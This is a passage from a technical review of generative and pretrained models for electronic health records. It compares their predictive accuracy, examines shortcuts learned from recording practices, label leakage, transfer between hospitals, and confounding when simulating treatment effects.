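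Sampling error does not fully explain the simulator's low score. In the Boston data, 39% of patients left intensive care within a day of the prediction. For an outcome this common, 20 futures give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which should affect the ranking of patients only slightly. Yet the simulator scored 0.564, compared with 0.798 for EveryQuery. Either its underlying model was weak or there was a problem with the futures it generated. They may have been too short, since the simulator's limit of 1,024 tokens left only 768 for the future after a full history, and a day in intensive care can produce hundreds of events.

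Other evidence suggests that this simulator was a weak example of its kind. In predicting death in intensive care, it scored 0.810 and EveryQuery scored 0.860. ETHOS, tested on patients from the same hospital, scored 0.927. The tests differed, because ETHOS made its prediction on arrival and the other two made theirs a day later. Still, this study does not show that EveryQuery beats simulation in general. Chandak and colleagues say a comparison with ETHOS would be a useful next step.

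Both models received at most 256 tokens of history, which would hold about three short hospital stays in the ETHOS format. Comet can use 8,192 tokens. A short history probably hurts both models, so it is hard to say which one the limit hurt more. EveryQuery fit slightly more history into its 256 tokens because it attaches times to events and needs no tokens for the gaps between them.

Some of the 100 questions at the academic medical centre are nearly duplicates, so together they provide less evidence than 100 distinct questions would. Ten ask whether a patient with heart failure will enter hospital within a year, and nine of those only add the condition that the patient does not start a particular drug in the next 30 days. Each model scores nearly the same on all ten, about 0.74 for EveryQuery and 0.70 for the simulator.

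The simulator did much better than EveryQuery on some questions that health systems often ask about the use of care. For general patients at the same centre, its AUROC for an emergency visit within a year was 0.821, compared with 0.728 for EveryQuery. For an outpatient visit within a year, its AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.543.

#### The saving in computation

EveryQuery needed about 580 times less computation per question than the simulator, partly because the simulator has nearly five times as many parameters.

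The ratio also applies only when the user asks a single question. One set of simulated futures can answer any number of questions without further simulation, while EveryQuery needs another run for each new window or condition. For all 38 Boston questions, the saving would be about 15-fold if each needed its own run. It would be larger in practice, because EveryQuery can score every code for the same window in one run.

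EveryQuery needs less computation, but its answers can be inconsistent. It computes each one separately, so a patient's 90-day risk can come out lower than their 30-day risk, which cannot happen when both are counted from the same completed simulated futures. Its probabilities rose with the length of the window, as they should, for 98.5% of the patient and code pairs in the Boston data but only 87.5% in the Northwestern data.

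Chandak and colleagues compared two zero-shot methods with each other but not with XGBoost or a clinical score, so their results do not show whether either method would beat a model trained for the task.

### A pretrained model with a fitted output

Another approach, between zero-shot prediction and training a model from scratch, is to train a logistic regression to predict one outcome from a pretrained network's summary of each patient. This requires labelled examples but no simulation. Guo and colleagues used this approach to compare tokenizations.

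Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested six pretrained models in this way at Columbia University and on the Boston data. Each model had about 120 million parameters. The 14 tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, stays of more than a week, and 11 diseases. For each disease, they tested only patients already at risk of it, which makes ranking patients harder and closer to the choices doctors face.

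The rivals were tuned regression and decision-tree models with two kinds of record summary, four combinations in all. Each fitted output and each rival could learn from up to 100,000 labelled examples. The table gives average ranks among seven entrants, where 1 is best:

| Model | Ranking patients, Columbia | Calibration, Columbia | Ranking patients, Boston | Calibration, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
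| MOTOR | 1.79 | 4.71 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.43 | 2.86 | 2.00 | 4.17 |
| Best of the four task-specific models | 3.57 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Llama design | 3.79 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Mamba design | 3.86 | 3.36 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.71 | 4.64 | 5.00 | 3.83 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 6.86 | 6.43 | 6.83 | 4.83 |

MOTOR ranked patients best at both sites. It is trained to predict when each of about 8,000 codes will next occur, rather than to predict the next token. The three next-token models, CEHR-GPT and the Llama and Mamba designs, were close to the task-specific models at Columbia. That comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because the task-specific row uses the best of four models for each task, while each pretrained model is evaluated individually. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are.

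MOTOR's calibration was among the worst of the pretrained models at Columbia. Differences in calibration were small with 100,000 examples, but the task-specific models had a more consistent advantage with few examples. A hospital that needs to rank patients by risk might therefore choose a different model from one that needs an estimate of each patient's risk.

Jeanselme and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples from 100 to 100,000. With few examples, the best pretrained model consistently beat the best task-specific one, except for rare conditions. The gap often shrank as the number of examples grew.

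The exceptions at Columbia were ischaemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which each affected fewer than 1% of the patients tested. The researchers suggest that pretraining included too few examples of these conditions for the networks to retain the signs that precede them. Fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on labelled examples, did not reliably help. For stroke at Columbia, it did not improve two of the three networks tested, and it worsened predictions for rare conditions in the Boston data.

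Results for ORA are consistent with these. Jing and colleagues tested it on seven yes-or-no tasks, four time-to-diagnosis tasks and four laboratory-value tasks, using the Columbia and Boston data. On average, ORA did better than the other pretrained models on the yes-or-no and timing tasks, whether it used a transformer or a Mamba network. Like MOTOR, ORA learns to predict the times of future events directly.

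Next-token training is therefore probably not the best way to prepare a model for a fitted output. Its advantage is that the same model can also simulate patient futures, an ability the Columbia benchmark was not designed to measure.

### Which kind of model to use

For one well-defined outcome with tens of thousands of labelled examples, a task-specific model is the sensible first choice. It needs only one run per patient, and its predicted risks are fitted to real outcomes. Models of this kind also beat Comet on almost half of the tasks outside the disease-sorting tests, mostly with very crude inputs. The case for a task-specific model is strongest for heart attack, stroke and laboratory values. Readmission is the clearest exception, and a hospital should test the generative model against its own best readmission model before paying for simulations.

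If a hospital has only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples and the outcome is not rare, a pretrained network with an output layer fitted to those examples will probably rank patients better. On present evidence, MOTOR is a better starting point than a next-token model. The hospital still has to check calibration, because such models were poorly calibrated when they had few labels.

Simulation is worth the computation when the questions are numerous, unknown in advance or about how events combine. For example, a health system might want to estimate the number of emergency visits next year, the chance that kidney injury comes before readmission, or the risk of any of five complications. EveryQuery can answer many new yes-or-no questions with less computation, but it predicts only whether a code occurs, so it cannot directly forecast how many visits a patient will make.

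Rare outcomes remain the hardest to predict. When a model simulates only a few dozen futures per patient, most patients get an estimate of zero for a rare outcome. The pretrained networks at Columbia had little advantage for outcomes with a prevalence below 1%. EveryQuery's high scores for rare codes are promising, but a hospital should compare it with an XGBoost model trained on every recorded case before using it.

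## Errors learned from how records are made, and transfer to other hospitals

Most published tests of generative record models use new patients from the same health system that supplied the training data. A model can do well on such a test partly by learning how that system keeps its records. The next token depends on which clinics send data, which tests a worried doctor orders and which codes a billing office adds after a death. Such patterns, called shortcuts, predict the outcome code without reflecting the patient's condition. They raise a model's score where it learned them but can cause errors at another hospital.

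### Where a diagnosis comes from

UK Biobank collects participants' diagnoses from questionnaires, general practices, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries, but not every source covers every participant in every period. If a man's hospital records are missing for ten years, his timeline lacks the diagnoses from those years that only hospitals make, and he looks like someone who never had those diseases.

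Delphi-2M learned to predict higher rates of hospital-recorded diseases for people who already had other hospital diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues found that, for diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in these people than in people without other hospital diagnoses. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

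A gap like this can arise without any difference in health. Suppose 10,000 people all have a 2% risk of septicaemia. The database has hospital records for 5,000 of them, and 2,000 of those already have a hospital diagnosis. Forty of these 2,000 people (2%) receive a septicaemia code. Among the other 8,000, only the 3,000 with hospital records can receive one, so 60 do (0.75%). A model trained on these data would predict septicaemia codes at 2.7 times the rate for people with any earlier hospital code, even one for a broken wrist.

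Some of the tenfold difference in Delphi-2M is probably real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. Shmatko and colleagues accept this, but they also found that diseases recorded mainly by the same source influence each other's predicted rates more strongly, which suggests that incomplete records are partly responsible. An analyst could separate the two causes by repeating the comparison only among people with complete hospital records, since any difference that remained could not come from a missing source.

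Delphi-2M's death rates are also misleading because UK Biobank includes no deaths from before participants joined, at ages from 37 to 73. Shmatko and colleagues found the discrepancy by comparing the model's yearly death rates with national statistics for the whole British population.

The same selection distorts the data on deadly diseases. If 100 people develop a cancer at age 50 and 80 of them die before recruitment begins, at most 20 can join, and the training data include none of the 80 deaths. UK Biobank also has so little follow-up after age 80 that the researchers do not consider the model reliable beyond that age.

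### Codes that repeat from visit to visit

Repeated diagnoses are easy to forecast, so a model can score well by copying old codes forward. The simplest check is to compare the model with a rule that only copies codes. A stricter check is to test it only on patients who have never had the code being predicted.

*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* describes RAVEN, a model trained on patients of NYU Langone Health in New York, which has records on 1.29 million people. RAVEN predicts the whole set of codes at a patient's next visit instead of one token at a time. To estimate a two-year risk, the user requests a prediction for a visit two years ahead, which the model produces in a single run without simulation.

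In training, RAVEN's developers gave less weight to codes that a patient already had. If a code has appeared *c* times before, its weight is

*w* = max(λᶜ, *w*ₘᵢₙ)

With λ = 0.5, the first diabetes code has a weight of 1 and the fourth 1/8. The minimum, *w*ₘᵢₙ, keeps the weight from vanishing. Setting λ to 1 turns the adjustment off.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 nearly doubled the on-time ratio for heart attack, which means that many more of the correct predictions came no later than the first recorded attack. But the adjustment barely changed how well the model ranked patients by their risk of a new disease. With λ = 0.5, the average AUROC across seven diseases rose from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five.

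Those scores come from a strict test. The researchers excluded every prediction for which the patient's history already contained a diagnosis or drug code that defined the disease. They also excluded patients whose disease began within a year of the prediction, since doctors may already have been investigating it. The table gives the average AUROC of RAVEN and its rivals:

| Model | Two years | Five years |
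|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, λ = 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| BERT-type model, trained separately for each disease | 0.767 | 0.757 |
| Best of three simulators, 64 futures per patient | 0.662 | 0.659 |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical chatbot model | 0.659 | 0.638 |

The simulators learned from the same New York records, but they still scored below RAVEN even when they ran up to 256 futures. For pancreatic cancer, all three models performed close to chance at both horizons. The penalty on repeated codes explains little of RAVEN's lead, because RAVEN scored 0.772 at two years without it.

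However, the simulators may have been weak examples. Two moved forward in fixed three-month steps. The third stopped after 512 tokens even if it had not reached the horizon, and the researchers counted those shortened futures as disease-free if the disease had not yet appeared. The results are a reason for caution about forecasting new disease by simulation, but they do not show how Comet would do on the same test.

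### Tests and treatments that reveal a suspicion

Two 60-year-old men with the same coded history arrive at an emergency department. For one of them, a doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. A model trained on such visits will probably raise its estimate of his heart attack risk before the result arrives. The higher estimate may well be correct, because doctors order the test for patients with chest pain, and the pain may appear nowhere else in the coded record. But the doctor learns nothing from it, because they already suspected a heart attack when they ordered the test.

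Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call such entries clinician-initiated data. These include diagnoses, as well as test orders, prescriptions and referrals that are not routine for the patient. They reflect a doctor's beliefs about the patient, which can be wrong.

Treatments also reflect what doctors suspect. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) gives the example of antibiotics that a doctor starts for suspected sepsis. A model that appears to detect sepsis early may only be detecting the prescription. Missing tests are informative too, because a test can be absent when a doctor judged it unnecessary (Zheng, 2026, *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*).

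One way to detect this dependence is to hide the test results but keep the orders. If the AUROC barely falls, the model relies mainly on the decision to test. This is easy to do with ETHOS and Comet because they use separate tokens for tests and values. Another way is to move the prediction time to just before the order. This is the fairer test for a model meant to help doctors decide whom to test, because they make that decision before any order exists.

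### Entries made too late to use

Some codes reveal the outcome because staff add them afterwards. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how strong this effect can be, using 422,534 admissions from the Boston hospital database that ETHOS also uses. They predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two kinds of decision-tree model scored almost as high. ETHOS scored 0.921 when predicting the same outcome at admission.

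The codes behind this result include brain death, cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care. In the logistic regression, the palliative care code multiplied the odds of death by 98. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea was also among the most important in one of the tree models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff have time to document such minor problems only when a patient is stable.

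The hospital finalizes these codes after discharge, so no doctor could use them to predict a death during the stay. The database's documentation explains this, yet using them this way is a common mistake. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs.

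The order of tokens can cause the same error in generative models. Comet's timelines place diagnoses before the tests of the same visit, so if an analyst cuts a timeline between the two, the model sees diagnoses that can reveal the test results it is asked to predict.

A "present on admission" label does not solve the problem, because American coding staff add it only after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer system stored each entry, and publishing a short statement of when each kind of information became available.

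The way researchers select records can also leak the outcome. In a badly designed test of sepsis prediction, records of patients with sepsis end when the sepsis begins, while all other records run to discharge. A model can then identify patients without sepsis from entries typical of the last days of a stay, such as weaning from a ventilator. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes this as a common leak. Researchers can prevent it by using the same rule to choose the prediction time for every patient.

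### Removing the suspected tokens

An audit can measure how much a model depends on entries like these, and Stanford HAI includes shortcut audits in its list of recommended tests. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the suspected tokens, with a reason for each, before looking at any results.
2. Estimate every test patient's risk from the full history.
3. Delete the suspected tokens from the histories and estimate the risks again, without changing the definition of the outcome.
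4. As a control, restore them and delete the same number of other tokens of similar age and frequency.
5. Retrain the model without the suspected tokens and repeat the test.

The control is necessary because deletion alone can make a prediction worse. It shortens the history and may leave a sequence that never occurs in real data, such as a value with no test before it. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) found in *Foundation models for electronic health records* that models trained on complete timelines gave unstable predictions when the timelines were cut at arbitrary points, sometimes between a test and its value.

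Retraining shows whether other entries can replace the deleted ones. An invented audit of heart attack predictions might give these results:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0.86 |
| Other tokens deleted (control) | 0.85 |
| Suspected tokens deleted | 0.74 |
| Model retrained without the suspected tokens | 0.80 |

Deleting the suspected tokens lowers the AUROC by 0.12, and judging by the control, only about 0.01 of this comes from deletion itself. Retraining recovers 0.06 because the new model learns to use other entries. The remaining 0.06 is the improvement in AUROC from adding the suspected tokens to the rest of the record.

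The analyst should also compare the average predicted risk before and after deleting the suspected token. If nearly every test patient has the token, deleting it could halve all the predicted risks and leave the AUROC unchanged.

If an analyst deletes a troponin order from a patient's history, the model may generate a new one in the first simulated hour, and the predicted risk of a heart attack then rises again. The analyst can prevent this by setting the probability of a troponin order to zero throughout the simulation, but the simulated futures then describe a hypothetical hospital where nobody orders the test.

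Removing a token can lower AUROC sharply even when the token is not a shortcut. Deleting HbA1c results would worsen predictions of diabetes, but those results measure the patient's blood sugar directly. The decision to keep a token should depend on whether it is available at the prediction time and would mean the same thing at another hospital.

The opposite test gives a model only the suspected information. Ramadan and colleagues did this with diagnosis codes, and RAVEN's developers did it with demographics and use of care. RAVEN's developers trained simple models on age, sex, race, ethnicity and the number of visits and codes, but not on which codes were recorded. Among people aged 45 or over, the best of these models predicted new heart failure within two years with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.810 for RAVEN. About three quarters of RAVEN's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5)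 was available without any specific diagnosis, drug or test result. Age is a risk factor for heart failure, so not all of this share comes from shortcuts, but a hospital should know that the detailed history added only the remaining quarter.

### Delphi-2M in Denmark

The most direct way to check what a model has learned is to test it on records from elsewhere. Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M to the records of 1.93 million Danes without retraining or adjusting it. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across diseases, compared with 0.69 for later records from UK Biobank, so it lost about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. It predicted mostly the same diseases well in both countries (correlation 0.76).

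The Danish data put the model at a disadvantage because they had no information on smoking, drinking or body mass, and the diagnoses came from a register of hospital care. The researchers also had to convert older diagnoses from ICD-8 to ICD-10. The British benchmark was slightly easier because most people in it had also supplied earlier records for training.

In other ways, the test was easy. Delphi-2M's broad diagnosis codes translate well between countries. The researchers also kept only the first occurrence of each disease, removed Danish codes that were absent from UK Biobank, and chose people aged 50 to 80 to match its age range. The result is good evidence that common diseases follow one another in a similar order in the UK and Denmark. It is much weaker evidence about how well models that depend on detailed local codes, tests and drug orders would transfer. AUROC also doesn't measure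 whether the predicted rates were too high or too low for Danes.

### RAVEN at Stanford

Transferring RAVEN from New York to California was harder. Its developers tested it on 2,212 patients from EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records. Each of the six tasks was to predict, at hospital discharge, whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of a given disease within a year.

Stanford's data use different code systems for diagnoses and drugs, so the researchers had to translate them. They could match 92% of the drug entries but only 29% of the diagnosis entries. The matched entries covered 54% of the distinct diagnosis codes, so the codes they lost were more common on average. RAVEN also had no tokens for vital signs. In total, it received about a quarter of the rows in the Stanford data.

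The rivals were four models that learned from labelled Stanford patients and could use the full data. With all available labels, the best rival had a higher AUROC than RAVEN on every task. These are four of the results:

| First diagnosis within a year | Best version of RAVEN | Best rival with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |
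| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

The comparison slightly favors RAVEN because the first column reports the best of its three versions for each task. The version with no penalty on repeated codes was best on four of the six tasks, so the penalty did not reliably help at the new hospital. Some results are also very uncertain. Only 20 test patients developed lupus, and the 95% interval for RAVEN's score on that task ran from 0.661 to 0.872.

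RAVEN was more competitive when labelled examples were scarce. For lupus and high blood pressure, it beat all four comparison models when they had 128 examples with the disease and 128 without. A hospital with so few labelled examples might reasonably start with a model trained elsewhere, even if that model can use only part of the hospital's records.

### From Boston to Chicago

Burkhart and colleagues found a much larger loss. They trained a next-token model of about a billion parameters on Boston hospital records from 2008 to 2019, then tested it at the University of Chicago on admissions from March 2020 to March 2022. They converted both sets of records to a common format designed for intensive care data. They left out diagnosis codes, because staff finalize these after discharge, and placed each laboratory result at the time it became available.

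The model did not simulate any futures. Burkhart and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to its internal summary of each patient's first 24 hours in hospital, using Boston outcomes. They then tried fine-tuning the whole network, first on Boston outcomes and then also on a small sample from Chicago. The AUROCs were:

| Outcome | Boston, regression | Chicago, regression | Chicago, fine-tuned in Boston | Chicago, fine-tuned in both |
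|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death held up at the new hospital, but predictions of intensive care admission were little better than chance. Burkhart and colleagues point out that death is a distinct and well-documented event. Admission to intensive care and the start of ventilation also depend on local policy, free beds and, in this period, pandemic emergency rules. Because the test data came from both a different hospital and different years, the study cannot show how much each contributed to the loss of accuracy.

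The sizes of the records suggest another cause. About 14% of the test patients in each city entered intensive care within the first day, but the first day's timeline averaged 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago.

Burkhart and colleagues also used a program to flag patients whose summaries looked unusual by Boston standards. The flagged Boston patients had records averaging 467 tokens, and 87% of these patients had entered intensive care within a day. The other Boston patients' records averaged 62 tokens, so a long record was a strong sign of intensive care there. In Chicago, even the patients who did not look unusual had records averaging 352 tokens, and only 9% of them had entered intensive care. A model that had learned to treat a long record as a sign of severe illness would misjudge ordinary Chicago patients, which probably explains part of the failure.

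The program flagged 48% of the Chicago admissions, compared with 9% in Boston, which was a useful warning that the two hospitals differed. The flags were less useful for deciding which predictions to trust. For ventilation, the regression's AUROC in Chicago was nearly the same for flagged patients (0.610) as for the rest (0.615).

Fine-tuning on about 7,000 Chicago admissions recovered most of the performance lost in predicting intensive care and ventilation. But the model then predicted death and long stays worse than it had after fine-tuning in Boston alone. The Chicago sample came from patients first admitted in the opening five weeks of the pandemic, which may have been a poor guide to the following two years. A hospital that adapts a model should therefore check each outcome separately on later patients, because an average across outcomes could hide the ones that got worse.

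Moving from Boston to Chicago could degrade a simulator's predictions more than it degraded these fitted outputs. The simulator would misinterpret the Chicago patient's first day, continue the stay with the tests and testing intervals used in Boston, and then base its next predictions on those simulated tests.

### Why models fail to transfer

#### Vocabularies

Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026) note in *Clin-JEPA* that hospitals name and measure things differently, so someone has to match each new hospital's entries to a model's fixed vocabulary. Their model instead reads each hour of the record as ordinary text, which a language model converts into numbers, so new tests don't have to be matched to a vocabulary. They tested the model on the Boston data, so their results do not show how well the approach transfers to other hospitals.

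Text descriptions of codes may help models transfer to other hospitals. According to *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, a summary of research by Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), these descriptions gave modest gains over a specialized record model at an outside site where many codes had no match, but they required far more computing.

Matching entries to a common format can hide differences between them as well as lose some of them. The format that Burkhart and colleagues used has one category for potassium measured in whole blood and potassium measured in serum. Doctors need to know which was measured to tell a dangerously high level from a false alarm caused by damaged blood cells.

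#### Coding habits

Even a perfect translation of the codes would not make hospitals use them in the same way. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) describes how money and unconfirmed diagnoses influence coding, and how coding varies with the type of admission. Codes for emergency patients may cover only the immediate complaint, while those for inpatients also include chronic diseases.

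Coding habits change what a predicted risk means. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals have low sodium, but the first hospital codes it for 100 of them and the second for 300. A model trained at the first hospital and perfectly calibrated for the code there will predict an average risk of 10%. At the second hospital, 30% of patients will receive the code, and at both hospitals 40% have low sodium.

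Laboratory results can reveal where diagnosis codes are incomplete. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (2024) compared codes with test results for seven conditions, including low sodium and kidney injury, in three groups of patients at Toronto and Stanford. A hospital can make the same comparison before it adopts a model. Recalibration can then correct the average predicted risk, but it cannot correct errors in how the model ranks patients that arise because staff code some kinds of patient more completely than others.

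#### Patient mix

Of the Chicago test patients, 65% were Black and 27% were white, compared with 17% and 68% of the Boston test patients. The Chicago patients were also about six years younger on average. In the RAVEN study, only 2% of the New York patients were over 80, compared with 13% of the Stanford patients. When a group is rare in the training data, a model has few examples of how disease develops in that group. The groups may also differ in why they come to hospital.

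#### Changes over time

A hospital's records can also change over time. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. A code for COVID-19 was added in 2020, so a model trained before then has no token for it.

Coding practices can also change without the introduction of a new code. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined predictions of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury as the data moved further from the training period. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers had defined by discharge codes. They suspect, but did not test, that changes in coding were responsible, because their definition of kidney injury used laboratory values, which are less likely to change with policy.

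Model performance declines less over time when the codes are broad and stable. Shmatko and colleagues found no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns during UK Biobank's follow-up, and Delphi-2M performed about as well on later records as in its other long-range tests. A hospital that predicts from this week's laboratory orders should expect faster change and repeat its checks more often.

### Who is missing from the training data

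The best-known models learned mostly from the records of people in rich countries, above all the United States and Britain, who had contact with the institutions that keep the data. UK Biobank's volunteers are more often white, and on average richer and better educated, than the British population. Comet's training data exclude adults who rarely see a doctor. The Stanford test data exclude patients with fewer than ten recorded events, so even an outside test can leave out the people a model has the least data on.

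The main models' training data include few children, but some other models are trained on children's records. *Pretrained transformer framework on pediatric claims data for population specific tasks* (Zeng, Linwood and Liu, 2022) describes a model trained on children's insurance claims, and PedsFM uses records from paediatric intensive care. Adult models are a poor substitute because children differ from adults in their diseases, normal laboratory ranges and drugs.

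Other people are in the data but have few records. If a woman cannot afford to see a doctor, her diabetes may go uncoded for years, and the model learns that patients like her have a low risk of a diabetes code. An ordinary test will not reveal the error, because the test data are missing the same diagnoses. Detecting it requires a measurement that does not depend on who seeks care, such as blood tests for a random sample of the population.

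Checking results by group also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. NYU Langone's records give an ethnicity, Hispanic or non-Hispanic, for only 17% of the patients in RAVEN's data, so nobody can check whether the model works equally well for both groups among the other 83%.

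## Asking what a different treatment would do

Suppose the invented heart failure patient's doctors want to know whether a stronger diuretic would keep her out of hospital. They could add the drug's token to the end of her timeline, simulate another 100 futures, and compare the share that include a readmission with the original 12%. If the new share were 18%, the drug would seem to do harm.

But the 18% estimates how often patients with her record return to hospital when their own doctors chose the stronger drug. Her doctors need to know how often such patients would return if all of them received it. The two rates differ because doctors prescribe stronger diuretics to patients who are retaining fluid. The drug's token raises the estimate partly because it signals that she is getting worse, much as a test order can show that a doctor suspects a disease.

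### When sicker patients get the drug

Take 2,000 invented patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 1,000 of the patients, mostly severe cases:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

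The treatment lowers the risk of death in both severe and mild cases, but 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients, because severe cases are more likely to be treated. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving the treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

To find the real effect, we apply each death rate to everyone with that severity *s*, whether or not they received the treatment:

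P(death if all are treated) = Σₛ P(death | treated, *s*) × P(*s*) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 17.5%

The same sum for no treatment gives 25%, so the treatment prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, although the raw comparison shows 9 extra deaths. This calculation is a simple case of g-computation. Lyu and colleagues describe writing a treatment into a record and simulating what follows as a Monte Carlo form of g-computation.

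If every timeline contains a severity code before the treatment decision, a well-trained model can learn all four death rates in the table. The drug token then adds no information about severity, and the simulation gives the right answer. If nothing else in the timelines indicates severity, the drug token acts as a proxy for it, and the model reproduces the misleading death rates of 25% and 16%.

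Most records fall between these extremes. Suppose doctors judge severity at the bedside, and the timeline contains only a laboratory test that separates severe from mild cases imperfectly. A model that had learned the data perfectly would give these average risks for the 2,000 patients:

| Patients the test classifies correctly | Risk with treatment | Risk without treatment | Apparent effect per 100 patients |
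|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 25.0% | 16.0% | 9.0 more deaths |
| 80% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 4.6 more deaths |
| 90% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 0.2 more deaths |
| 95% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 3.1 fewer deaths |
| 100% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 7.5 fewer deaths |

A life-saving treatment looks useless even with a test that is right for nine patients in ten. An ordinary calibration check would not reveal this, because in every row the model's risks are correct for patients who received the treatment their doctors chose, and wrong only for patients whose treatment the user has changed.

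### Conditions for a valid answer

Simulated futures can estimate the effect of a treatment if several conditions hold:

- The record before the decision contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Patients of every kind sometimes received the treatment and sometimes did not. If doctors treat every severe case, the data contain no untreated severe cases to learn from.
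- The token stands for one definite treatment. Comet's drug tokens, which lack a dose, do not.
- Entries placed before the treatment really preceded the decision. Lyu and colleagues help to ensure this by placing observations before treatments that have the same time stamp.
- The treatment does not change how staff record the outcome. Patients on a new drug may have more blood tests, which uncover more disease.
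- The model simulates the following days accurately, including the later treatment decisions. The result then describes the drug followed by that hospital's usual care.

Coded records rarely meet the first condition. A doctor may choose a drug because the patient looks frail, lives alone or refused the alternative, and these reasons are recorded only in free text, if at all. No one can confirm from the record alone that nothing is missing.

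Shmatko and colleagues, who developed Delphi-2M, caution against reading its time-ordered links between diseases as causes that someone could act on to change a patient's future. When they measured how much each diagnosis changed the predicted rate of another, the influence was often about equally strong in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the network's internal map, which places diagnoses that occur together close to each other. Causes rarely work equally in both directions. Diabetes damages the retina, and a code for retinal damage may well predict a diabetes code, but treating the eye does not prevent diabetes.

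Some what-if questions depend less on treatment effects. When Li and colleagues increased the number of staffed beds in their virtual intensive care unit from 12 to 32, the average wait for admission fell from 43.6 hours to 0.2. The researchers wrote the rules linking beds to waiting, so the model did not have to learn them from confounded data. The model still had to generate realistic lengths of stay, and a simpler patient model gave a wait of only 25.1 hours with 12 beds. Their comparison of staffing rules was simplified, because delayed care did not affect the simulated patients' health.

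### Drug tokens tested against known effects

Researchers can test a simulator on drugs whose effects are already known. Lyu and colleagues did this with their intensive care model, TWICE, using controls specified in advance. They inserted drugs with known side effects and pairs of treatments that should push a measurement in opposite directions. They also inserted an inert drug to check that a new token does not change the forecast by itself.

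The inert drug barely changed the forecasts, and the model reproduced the side effects. But for the values that treatments are meant to correct, the opposite treatment moved the forecast in the same direction as the right one. The researchers expected this if the model associates treatment orders with illness. Their example is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors start it when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so a model may predict lower pressure after somebody adds the drug to the record.

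*FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller model trained on Boston hospital records. For each of ten pairs of a drug and an outcome, the researchers simulated 500 patients with and without the drug. Four results matched the drug's known effect, two reflected the circumstances in which doctors use the drug, and four were wrong. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, so most of the errors were not due to chance.

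In a further test on 200 patients, they shuffled the order of entries in each history before inserting the drug. The table shows how far the drug moved the average result, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring fifths of the test's range:

| Drug and test | Known effect | History in order | History shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid, blood glucose | Raises it | +0.155 | +0.077 |
| Diuretic, potassium | Lowers it | −0.048 | −0.022 |
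| Insulin, blood glucose | Lowers it | +0.047 | +0.054 |

Shuffling halved the two correct effects, which suggests those effects depend on the patient's clinical state. It did not reduce the wrong effect of insulin. The model apparently learned to associate insulin with high glucose, whatever else has happened to the patient.

A plausible explanation for all these results is that doctors give insulin because glucose is high but don't give steroids for that reason. Confounding is therefore strongest for the value a drug is meant to correct and weaker for its side effects. A simulated side effect deserves somewhat more trust than a simulated benefit, except when doctors avoid the drug in patients prone to that side effect. For example, if doctors avoid a drug in patients with weak kidneys, those who receive it have healthier kidneys, and the drug may appear to protect them.

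Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to improve their model with further training that rewarded it for simulating preferred outcomes. This did not teach the model which drugs produce those outcomes. Before the training, the model got the direction right in all three comparisons they checked, and afterwards it got none right.

### Changing age and test results instead of treatments

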